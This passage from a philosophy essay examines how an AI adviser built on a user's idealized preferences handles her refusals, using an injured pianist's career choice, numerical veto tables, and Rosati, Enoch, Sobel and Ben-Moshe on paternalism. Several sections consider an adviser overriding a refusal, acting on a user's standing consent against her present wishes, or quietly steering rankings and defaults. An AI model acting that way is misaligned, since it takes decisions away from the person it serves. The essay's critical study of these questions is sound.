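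1. **Take a baseline answer.** The system asks both questions before it reveals any verdict. This detects agreement that the adviser produced or that Ines had already reached without it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a similar method, recording people's first answers so that the researchers could separate justified changes of mind from unjustified ones. The option to be unsure matters because AI advice tends to remove it. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped suspending judgement, and some gave up answers they would have got right.

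2. **Give a balanced explanation.** The system presents the main considerations for teaching and for performing at similar length, in a neutral tone and at a pace Ines controls. It links to its evidence and lists what it does not know. Ines then states in her own words the best reason against the verdict. If she cannot, she has not taken in the explanation. If her agreement disappears once she hears the costs, it would have depended on leaving them out.

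3. **Get an independent counter-case.** Someone who has not seen the adviser's explanation makes the best honest case for staying on the stage. This detects agreement with whoever spoke last, and gives a missing fact another chance to appear. A different AI system could do it, but models also tend to overlook missing steps in reasoning, so a hand therapist or a pianist who kept playing after an injury would be better. If Ines changes her mind because she has learned of a new operation, that counts in her favour. If she swings each time without being able to give a reason, neither answer is worth much.

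4. **Wait.** After about three weeks without reminders, the system asks both questions again, before Ines cancels anything. This detects agreement that came from fatigue, mood or the pressure of the conversation. If her answer has changed, she may simply have forgotten the facts, so the system shows her a short, plain list of them and asks once more. If the list restores her earlier answer, the facts were probably responsible for it. If only the original speech would restore it, they probably were not.

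5. **Follow up.** Some months later, the designer looks at what Ines has done when she was free to choose, and asks how she feels about it. This detects agreement that never affected her life, and mistakes that she could not have foreseen. Regret is measurable with the Decision Regret Scale, a validated set of five questions that researchers used with imagined decisions in *Would I regret being different?* (2025). Low regret does not prove that the advice was good, so the designer should also ask what she now thinks of the life she gave up. If possible, she should try a reversible version, such as a month of trial lessons, so that some of this evidence arrives before the main decision.

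When Ines is asked about the source at the baseline, she does not yet know what her informed self would want, so she cannot claim to respect that self just because she likes its verdict. Two invented sets of answers show how this helps.

| When the system asks | Ines A: wants to teach | Ines A: cares about the source | Ines B: wants to teach | Ines B: cares about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
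| Baseline | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| After the explanation | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After the counter-case | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Three weeks later | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Ines A's answers are much better evidence that the second tier is met, even though by the end she would probably refuse the post. She lost most of her enthusiasm for teaching, but she cared throughout about what she would want if she knew more. Ines B's interest in her informed self appeared with the explanation and vanished when she heard the other side. If the designer had asked whether she agreed straight after the explanation, Ines B would have seemed more convinced than Ines A.

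## Handling refusals without restoring ignorance and bias

Suppose Ines, the injured pianist, has heard both cases, waited three weeks and still says no to teaching. The designer then has to decide whether her refusal defeats the adviser's claim that teaching would be good for her, or only stops the adviser from acting on it.

Ines refuses because she thinks teachers are people who failed on the stage, a view she picked up at twelve and has never examined. If her refusal defeats the verdict, what is good for her depends on a childhood prejudice, and the designer has brought back an error that idealization was supposed to remove. The designer could instead count only the refusals of an improved Ines, who has lost the prejudice and knows what teaching is like. But that Ines is the one who recommended teaching, so asking her to confirm the recommendation provides no independent check. It also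 gives no say to the actual Ines, who has to live with the decision.

A compromise is to count what Ines says after a night's sleep and with the surgeon's report in front of her, which is roughly what Rosati's ordinary optimal conditions require. This removes panic and some ignorance but leaves the prejudice, because a calm, rested person can still look down on teachers. The designer could then correct the prejudice, her ignorance of classrooms, and her attachment to applause. Each correction makes the refusal better informed but less recognizably hers, and there is no obvious place to stop.

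### Approving a standpoint or approving each verdict

Rosati can answer that her requirement never gave the actual person a veto over particular goods. The second tier tests only conditions C, and Ines as she would be under those conditions assesses the options. The prejudice against teachers could cause a problem only if it made the actual Ines stop respecting her informed self's wishes in general, and she can despise teachers and still respect those wishes.

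So Ines is like a patient who cannot read a scan but can tell that a radiologist's opinion of it is worth having. The patient's ignorance would do much more harm if every line of the radiologist's report needed her approval.

This answer defends a theory well, since a theory can be true of Ines without anyone asking her anything. It helps much less when a system needs her to approve each verdict. She then has to answer "Should I teach?", the question her prejudice affects, and the next verdict exposes another prejudice or gap in her knowledge.

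A designer could copy Rosati more closely by asking Ines only about the standpoint. But Ines will also see the verdicts, and an unwelcome one can change her opinion of its source. In January she says she would like to be guided by a better-informed self. In March she hears that this self would want her to teach, and she concludes that anyone who wants that must have stopped caring about music. Such a change of mind can be reasonable. A patient whose hand was scanned should doubt a radiologist who reports a broken leg. The change is less reasonable if Ines's only objection to the verdict is that she dislikes it. The protocol in the last section asks about the source before revealing any verdict, which at least shows the designer when her opinion changed.

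### Enoch's question and Sobel's reply

Whether Ines's actual attitudes should have any power over the verdict depends partly on why philosophers idealize attitudes at all. The charge mentioned earlier, that they have no good reason to, comes from Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), whose argument Sobel summarizes as a dilemma. A theory that gives authority to actual desires has a natural rationale but yields hopeless results. Idealizing improves the results, but Enoch argues that the good reasons for idealizing assume there are already facts about value for the idealized desires to track.

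Enoch examined four possible reasons for idealizing:

- **Accuracy.** Idealizing might make the answer more reliable. Enoch's example of the watch was his reply to this.
- **Better results.** Enoch granted for the sake of argument that idealized theories give the right answers. He replied that a great many theories could be built to match those answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour.
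- **Ordinary practice.** People who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thought they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent value to discover.
- **Revision.** A theorist can admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps most of it. Enoch conceded that his argument does not damage this reason.

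The concession is large, because, as Sobel notes, many prominent defenders of idealization offered their theories in just this spirit.

Enoch also argued for treating actual desires as the default, because the intuition that a person's good must suit or engage her is about the person as she is, not her ideal adviser. He suspected that theorists start from actual responses for this reason, find that the results are bad, and then idealize to fix them, which he considered ad hoc.

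Sobel defends informed desires by arguing that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If Ines wants another season because she pictures herself playing as she did at thirty, she wants the season as she falsely imagines it. Correcting her picture takes only facts about what the season would be like. Sobel adds that a wish to rig the answers is an odd explanation for the popularity of full-information accounts. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, so someone trying to secure particular answers would be unlikely to choose this procedure.

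He also rejects the default. If all of a person's actual desires had authority, so would the ones she disowns, which is a poor way to prevent alienation. People also don't usually feel threatened by what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town, for example, ask the locals where to eat without worrying that the answer will give them desires that aren't their own.

Enoch rejected this in a further paper, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems right that idealization has a rationale that doesn't presuppose independent facts about value. But he says only that people are *typically* not alienated from their informed desires, and restaurants are a typical case, while an Ines who has taken everything in and remains unmoved is not. (Sobel would resist Rosati's two tiers, though he thinks they do more to prevent alienation than deferring to every actual desire would.) In the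 abstract of a talk, Dorsey makes the related complaint that critics and defenders alike have overlooked how different the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can be. Idealization that corrects Ines's picture of a classroom differs from idealization that gives her a new temperament, and Sobel's rationale supports the first much more clearly.

Enoch's argument makes a veto over the truth of verdicts look unattractive to a designer. If attitudes ground value and actual attitudes are the default, Ines's refusal counts despite all her ignorance, a result Enoch calls hopeless. If attitudes do not ground value, her refusal is only evidence about what is good for her, like a patient's remark that the tablets aren't helping.

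Sobel's view gives a refusal more weight, provided the refusal concerns the real option. Ines may be picturing bored beginners when the conservatoire's pupils are gifted seventeen-year-olds. In that case, her refusal has little bearing on the real job. If she keeps refusing once she has an accurate picture, her refusal does count against the verdict. So the adviser should find out what Ines thinks she is refusing before giving her refusal any weight.

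### Preferences that fit a narrow life

Accurate information helps less when people have learned to want only what was open to them. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The woman from the discussion of strict internalism has them because she was raised to believe that education is not for people like her. If an adviser recommends a course and her refusal is enough to defeat that verdict, her upbringing determines what is good for her.

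Agreement can have the same kind of history. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes a patient who consents to risky surgery because novels, films, school lessons and parents have all taught that only productive lives are valuable, and the illness threatens the one kind of work that counts as productive. According to the post, we might feel that this consent is not completely effective and that a surgeon who went ahead would not have acted well. A system that checks only refusals would accept such consent without examining it. If Ines had grown up with these ideas, she might accept the teaching post with relief because she could not imagine being worth anything without a job.

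Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, thinks that adaptive preferences have a flaw of rationality, but that it is not clear that this flaw matters morally or politically. He thinks the important question is whether they also have a flaw of autonomy. The distinction is useful because people often act on irrational preferences, and we don't usually think this entitles others to stop them. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, explains that on Enoch's criterion, choices with the autonomy flaw lack the usual protection against interference.

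An AI adviser is badly placed to use such a criterion because it would have to infer someone's upbringing from a few remarks. The criterion would also give the least weight to refusals from the people whose lives had been most restricted.

Rosati's test does not handle these cases easily either. The woman who thinks education is not for people like her may be awake, calm and attentive to the available information, and still not care what an educated version of herself would want. Under the test, education could still be good for her if she respected another standpoint that favours it, perhaps what she would want if her parents had encouraged her to study. But she may not respect that one either.

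A defender of Rosati could draw on her argument from autonomy. If a person's good has to suit her as someone capable of governing herself, an upbringing that stunted this capacity has damaged the standpoint from which she judges. The defender could then say that a person with this damage is not in ordinary optimal conditions, as Hawkins says of severe depression. This exclusion is harder to apply to upbringing, because someone who has recovered from depression can compare her two states, while a woman with only one upbringing has nothing to compare it with. Full information might not help either. If she has no sense of herself as a person whose flourishing matters, she may learn everything about university life and still not want it for herself. Her informed self would then refuse too, and an adviser relying on that self would never recommend the course.

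### A veto over a thousand verdicts

A veto can bring both gains and losses. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 verdicts about what would be good for its users, and 900 are right. It acts only on those the user ratifies.

| How users respond | Right verdicts that pass | Wrong verdicts that pass | Accuracy of those that pass | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
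| They ratify 70% of right and 40% of wrong verdicts | 630 | 40 | 94% | 270 |
| A persuasive explanation wins 90% of both | 810 | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| They ratify 60% of right and 80% of wrong verdicts | 540 | 80 | 87% | 360 |

Accuracy after the veto depends on how much more often users ratify right verdicts than wrong ones. Before the veto, the odds that a verdict is right are 9 to 1. In the second row, users are 1.75 times as likely to ratify a right verdict as a wrong one (70 divided by 40), so the odds among the verdicts that pass rise to 15.75 to 1, which is 94% accuracy. With the persuasive explanation, users ratify right and wrong verdicts equally often, so the designer learns nothing from the veto about which verdicts are right. In the last row, the wrong verdicts are the flattering ones, so users ratify them more often than the right ones and the veto lowers accuracy.

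Even the useful veto is expensive. It stops 60 wrong verdicts and 270 right ones, or 4.5 right verdicts for every wrong one. On these figures it is worth having only if acting on a wrong verdict does, on average, more than 4.5 times as much harm as losing a right one. That is plausible when the adviser can sell someone's house and much less so when it picks a film. (This leaves aside the person's right to decide, which may justify a veto that does more harm than good.)

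The average also doesn't show which right verdicts are lost. Suppose the user's informed and actual attitudes differ for 300 of the 900 right verdicts. Users ratify 30% of these and 95% of the other 600, so 90 and 570 pass. If 40 wrong verdicts pass as before, accuracy is again 94%, and a designer who looked only at that figure would see an improvement. But 210 of the 240 lost verdicts come from the group where informed and actual attitudes differ, which is the group for which theorists introduced idealization. That group made up a third of the right verdicts before the veto and makes up about a seventh afterwards, so most of the right verdicts that remain match attitudes users already had.

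All of this assumes that a verdict can be right even when the user refuses it. Some of the 270 users who refused will have done so because they misread a leaflet, and it is hard to believe that their mistake changed what was good for them. Someone who thinks that a refusal makes a verdict wrong will say that the 270 refused verdicts were never right, so the adviser's accuracy was 63% from the start and the veto in the second row loses nothing.

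### Paternalism in the name of an ideal self

If a refusal can be mistaken, an adviser may be tempted to override it. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, adopts a definition on which one person treats another paternalistically if he

1. limits her liberty or interferes with her decision-making;
2. does so against her will, without her consent, or contrary to her values or with indifference to them; and
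3. does so for her own good.

Ben-Moshe interprets the first condition broadly enough to cover manipulation and interference with a person's access to information.

Ben-Moshe then asks whose standard makes a person's judgment mistaken. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes, because society considers such beliefs mistaken, applies a standard from outside the patient. An adviser that overrode Ines because her informed self wants her to teach would apply a standard that is in some sense her own. He calls this second kind of paternalism internal and thinks it is easier to justify.

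Ben-Moshe acknowledges the objection that a patient may resent an unwanted treatment just as much when the doctor tells her that her ideal self would have chosen it. He replies that it matters whether she could come to recognize that self's authority by deliberating from her present outlook, without a blow to the head or a nonrational conversion. This is close to Rosati's second tier, though Rosati asks about caring rather than recognizing authority. On Ben-Moshe's account, paternalism would be easiest to justify when the standard comes from the person's own improved judgments and she could be brought to see its authority by reasoning.

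Paternalism that is easier to justify may still be unjustified. Ben-Moshe says that its risks may outweigh its benefits, and he warns that a paternalist may project his own values onto someone and call them her ideal self's. An AI adviser adds to this risk because its "informed Ines" is its own prediction, and a bias from its training could appear in that prediction as something Ines deeply wants.

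In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes nonalienation from sovereignty, which are easy to confuse here. Roughly, nonalienation means that a person's life fits what she cares about, and sovereignty means that she is the one who decides. An adviser could arrange a life that fits Ines perfectly and still take the decision away from her. She could also make every decision herself and end up with a life she finds alien.

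### Letting a refusal defeat the verdict

Under the simplest rule, if Ines says no, the adviser drops its claim that teaching would be good for her. This rule addresses nonalienation directly, because the adviser doesn't keep insisting that something benefits a person who finds nothing in it. If the adviser tells someone like Ann, whose religion shames and demeans her, that her religion is good for her, it drops that claim when she rejects it.

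The rule fails when the refusal rests on ignorance, prejudice or an upbringing like the one described above. It can also make the adviser worse over time. If developers treat each refused verdict as an error and train the adviser to avoid them, it will learn to recommend what people already want.

The usual objection to paternalism has little force here, since nobody interferes with what Ines does. But she might ask a year later whether she would have been better off teaching. An adviser bound by her refusal would have to say no, or at least keep quiet, even if its evidence pointed to yes. If its developers chose this rule to spare her feelings, they would be controlling what she is told for her own good, which may also be paternalistic on Ben-Moshe's broad definition.

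### Letting a refusal stop only the action

The adviser can instead keep its opinion without acting on it, as a surgeon does when a patient refuses an operation. If Ines asks, it tells her that it still thinks she would be better off teaching. This rule protects her sovereignty without making what is good for her depend on her answer.

Ines's refusal has this force even if she is badly informed. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions, contrary to a widely held view. If he is right, an adviser cannot set aside Ines's refusal in the name of her autonomy merely because it knows more than she does.

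Ben-Moshe quotes an old exception from John Stuart Mill. If someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Taking the glass from the man who thinks his petrol is gin would be the same sort of act. Mill did not extend the exception to cases where the harm is a danger but not a certainty. In those cases, he thought others should warn the person and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect properly. Ines knows that she will *probably* lose the feeling in two fingers if she continues for another season. The adviser has already warned her, so Mill would not allow it to do anything more.

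Under this rule, the person usually misses out on the benefit. Ines may lose the feeling in those fingers and never find out that she would have loved teaching. The rule can also fail more subtly, when the adviser's opinion influences other tasks. For example, Ines might ask for summer engagements and get a list that begins with two masterclasses for students. To prevent this, the refusal has to apply to rankings, reminders and defaults as well as to letters and bookings.

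Here the adviser can be criticized for too little paternalism or too much. A paternalist will say that it is letting Ines ruin her hand because of a prejudice she acquired at twelve. Ines may find it condescending that a machine still believes it knows better. Her complaint would be fair if the adviser kept raising the subject. But friends and doctors often hold an unwelcome opinion and mention it only when asked, and most people do not feel wronged by this.

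### Letting a refusal start a review

Ben-Moshe's main example shows why someone might want more than this. Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three, has fallen from a horse and will be paralysed and on a ventilator for life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should not grant the request, because the trauma has kept him from thinking in terms of his long-held values.

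On the internal view that Ben-Moshe describes, the doctors could decline to disconnect Mr. R.'s ventilator while leaving him free to think and talk. If he works through his first reactions over an extended period and still prefers to die, they should concede that this may be what he really values. Ben-Moshe sets no fixed time limit, since it depends on the person and the situation, but he says that beyond some point the doctors' continued insistence may be a mistake or "mere bluff". He also asks that the doctors, or people close to Mr. R., know him well, keep deliberating with him and beware of imposing their own values. They should have to explain to others, who can hold them to account, why they believe Mr. R. could come to recognize the authority of his true or ideal self.

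Ines's adviser can be gentler and obey her refusal at once while it reviews the decision, because refusing leaves her where she was, whereas disconnecting Mr. R. would end any chance of reconsidering. The adviser would check what job she thinks she has turned down and ask whether she knows something it has missed. It could also point out that her opinion of teachers seems to date from childhood and ask whether she still holds it. If she disowns the opinion, she has corrected herself by her own standards, and if she keeps it, the adviser learns that her refusal is more settled than it looked.

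Unlike the other rules, a review offers a regular way to correct the adviser's mistakes as well as hers. It typically fails by never ending. Suppose the adviser puts every refused verdict again to the users who ratify 70% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, with the same chances of a yes. Another 189 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones pass. The accuracy of all ratified verdicts falls from 94% to 93%, and after a third round to 92%. Only 89% of the verdicts ratified on the second asking are right, slightly below the adviser's accuracy before anyone had a veto. Repeating the question gradually loses the information that the refusals provided. A review should therefore bring in something new, such as a fact about the post, and end when neither side has anything to add.

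The objection from paternalism is that delay is also interference. Mr. R. spends those weeks on a ventilator he has asked his doctors to remove, and someone who thinks a capable patient's refusal is final will say that the doctors wrong him every day. The objection is much weaker when the refusal takes effect at once, although a review that Ines cannot decline would still pressure her.

### Letting the user refuse only the adviser

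The remaining rule follows Rosati's answer most closely. Under it, Ines decides whose judgment to trust but cannot reject individual verdicts. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, defend this kind of choice in *Positive Alignment*. They think some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, while others should be able to choose one that fosters their long-term development. They distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

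This rule prevents Ines's ignorance about particular options from defeating particular verdicts. In the numerical example, a user who accepts the adviser keeps all 900 right verdicts, including the 300 where her informed and actual attitudes differ, but she also gets all 100 wrong ones. If she rejects the adviser, she loses all the verdicts. The rule therefore concentrates the risk in a single choice, which people may make badly. Someone might pick an adviser that flatters him or shares his faith in the insights of a ten-day fast. The disagreement over which ideal self to trust would then affect all the advice he receives.

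How paternalistic the rule is depends on what the choice authorizes. If it covers only opinions, Ines agrees to let the adviser hold views she dislikes, and there is little to object to. If it covers actions, the adviser may write to the conservatoire while she is telling it not to, citing her approval in January. Her general consent to guidance is a poor substitute for her consent to this letter. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that a system can easily overstep if it contains hidden normative beliefs and pushes users towards a limited set of values. A user who signed up without knowing about those beliefs has not authorized them.

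Letting Ines dismiss the adviser whenever she likes would remove most of the objection and most of the rule's advantage. She could replace the adviser as soon as it recommended teaching, so she would have a veto over each verdict after all.

### What each rule does with Ines's refusal

The four rules differ most when Ines's reasons differ. In the table, the last rule gives the adviser authority to act.

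| Why Ines refuses | Refusal defeats the verdict | Refusal stops only the action | Refusal starts a review | Ines can refuse only the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the pupils are bored beginners | The adviser drops a claim that she has never really considered | It sends no letter but keeps its opinion | It describes the actual pupils, and she answers again | It sends the letter, although she has misunderstood the post |
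| She looks down on teachers | A childhood prejudice settles what is good for her | It sends no letter, and the prejudice may cost her a better life | It asks whether she still holds the opinion, and accepts her answer | It sends the letter, and her prejudice has no effect |
| She has understood everything and does not care | It stops insisting on a good to which nothing in her responds | It sends no letter but may keep an opinion that is false if Rosati is right | It finds nothing to correct, and the refusal stands | It sends the letter to a school where she does not want to work |

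No single column is satisfactory in every case. If Ines has misunderstood the post, only the review corrects her mistake without going behind her back. If she does not care, the first rule is right, provided that two-tier internalism is true and no other standpoint she respects favours teaching. Since that theory is still disputed, the adviser should keep the claim but lower its confidence and say why.

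The second and third rules also work well together. Ines's refusal takes effect immediately, whatever her reasons, and the adviser then asks once, with her permission, whether either of them has missed anything. After that conversation, she may still look down on teachers and play another season. The designer has to accept this, because any rule that would prevent it would also let the adviser send letters against Ines's wishes even when she has made no mistake.
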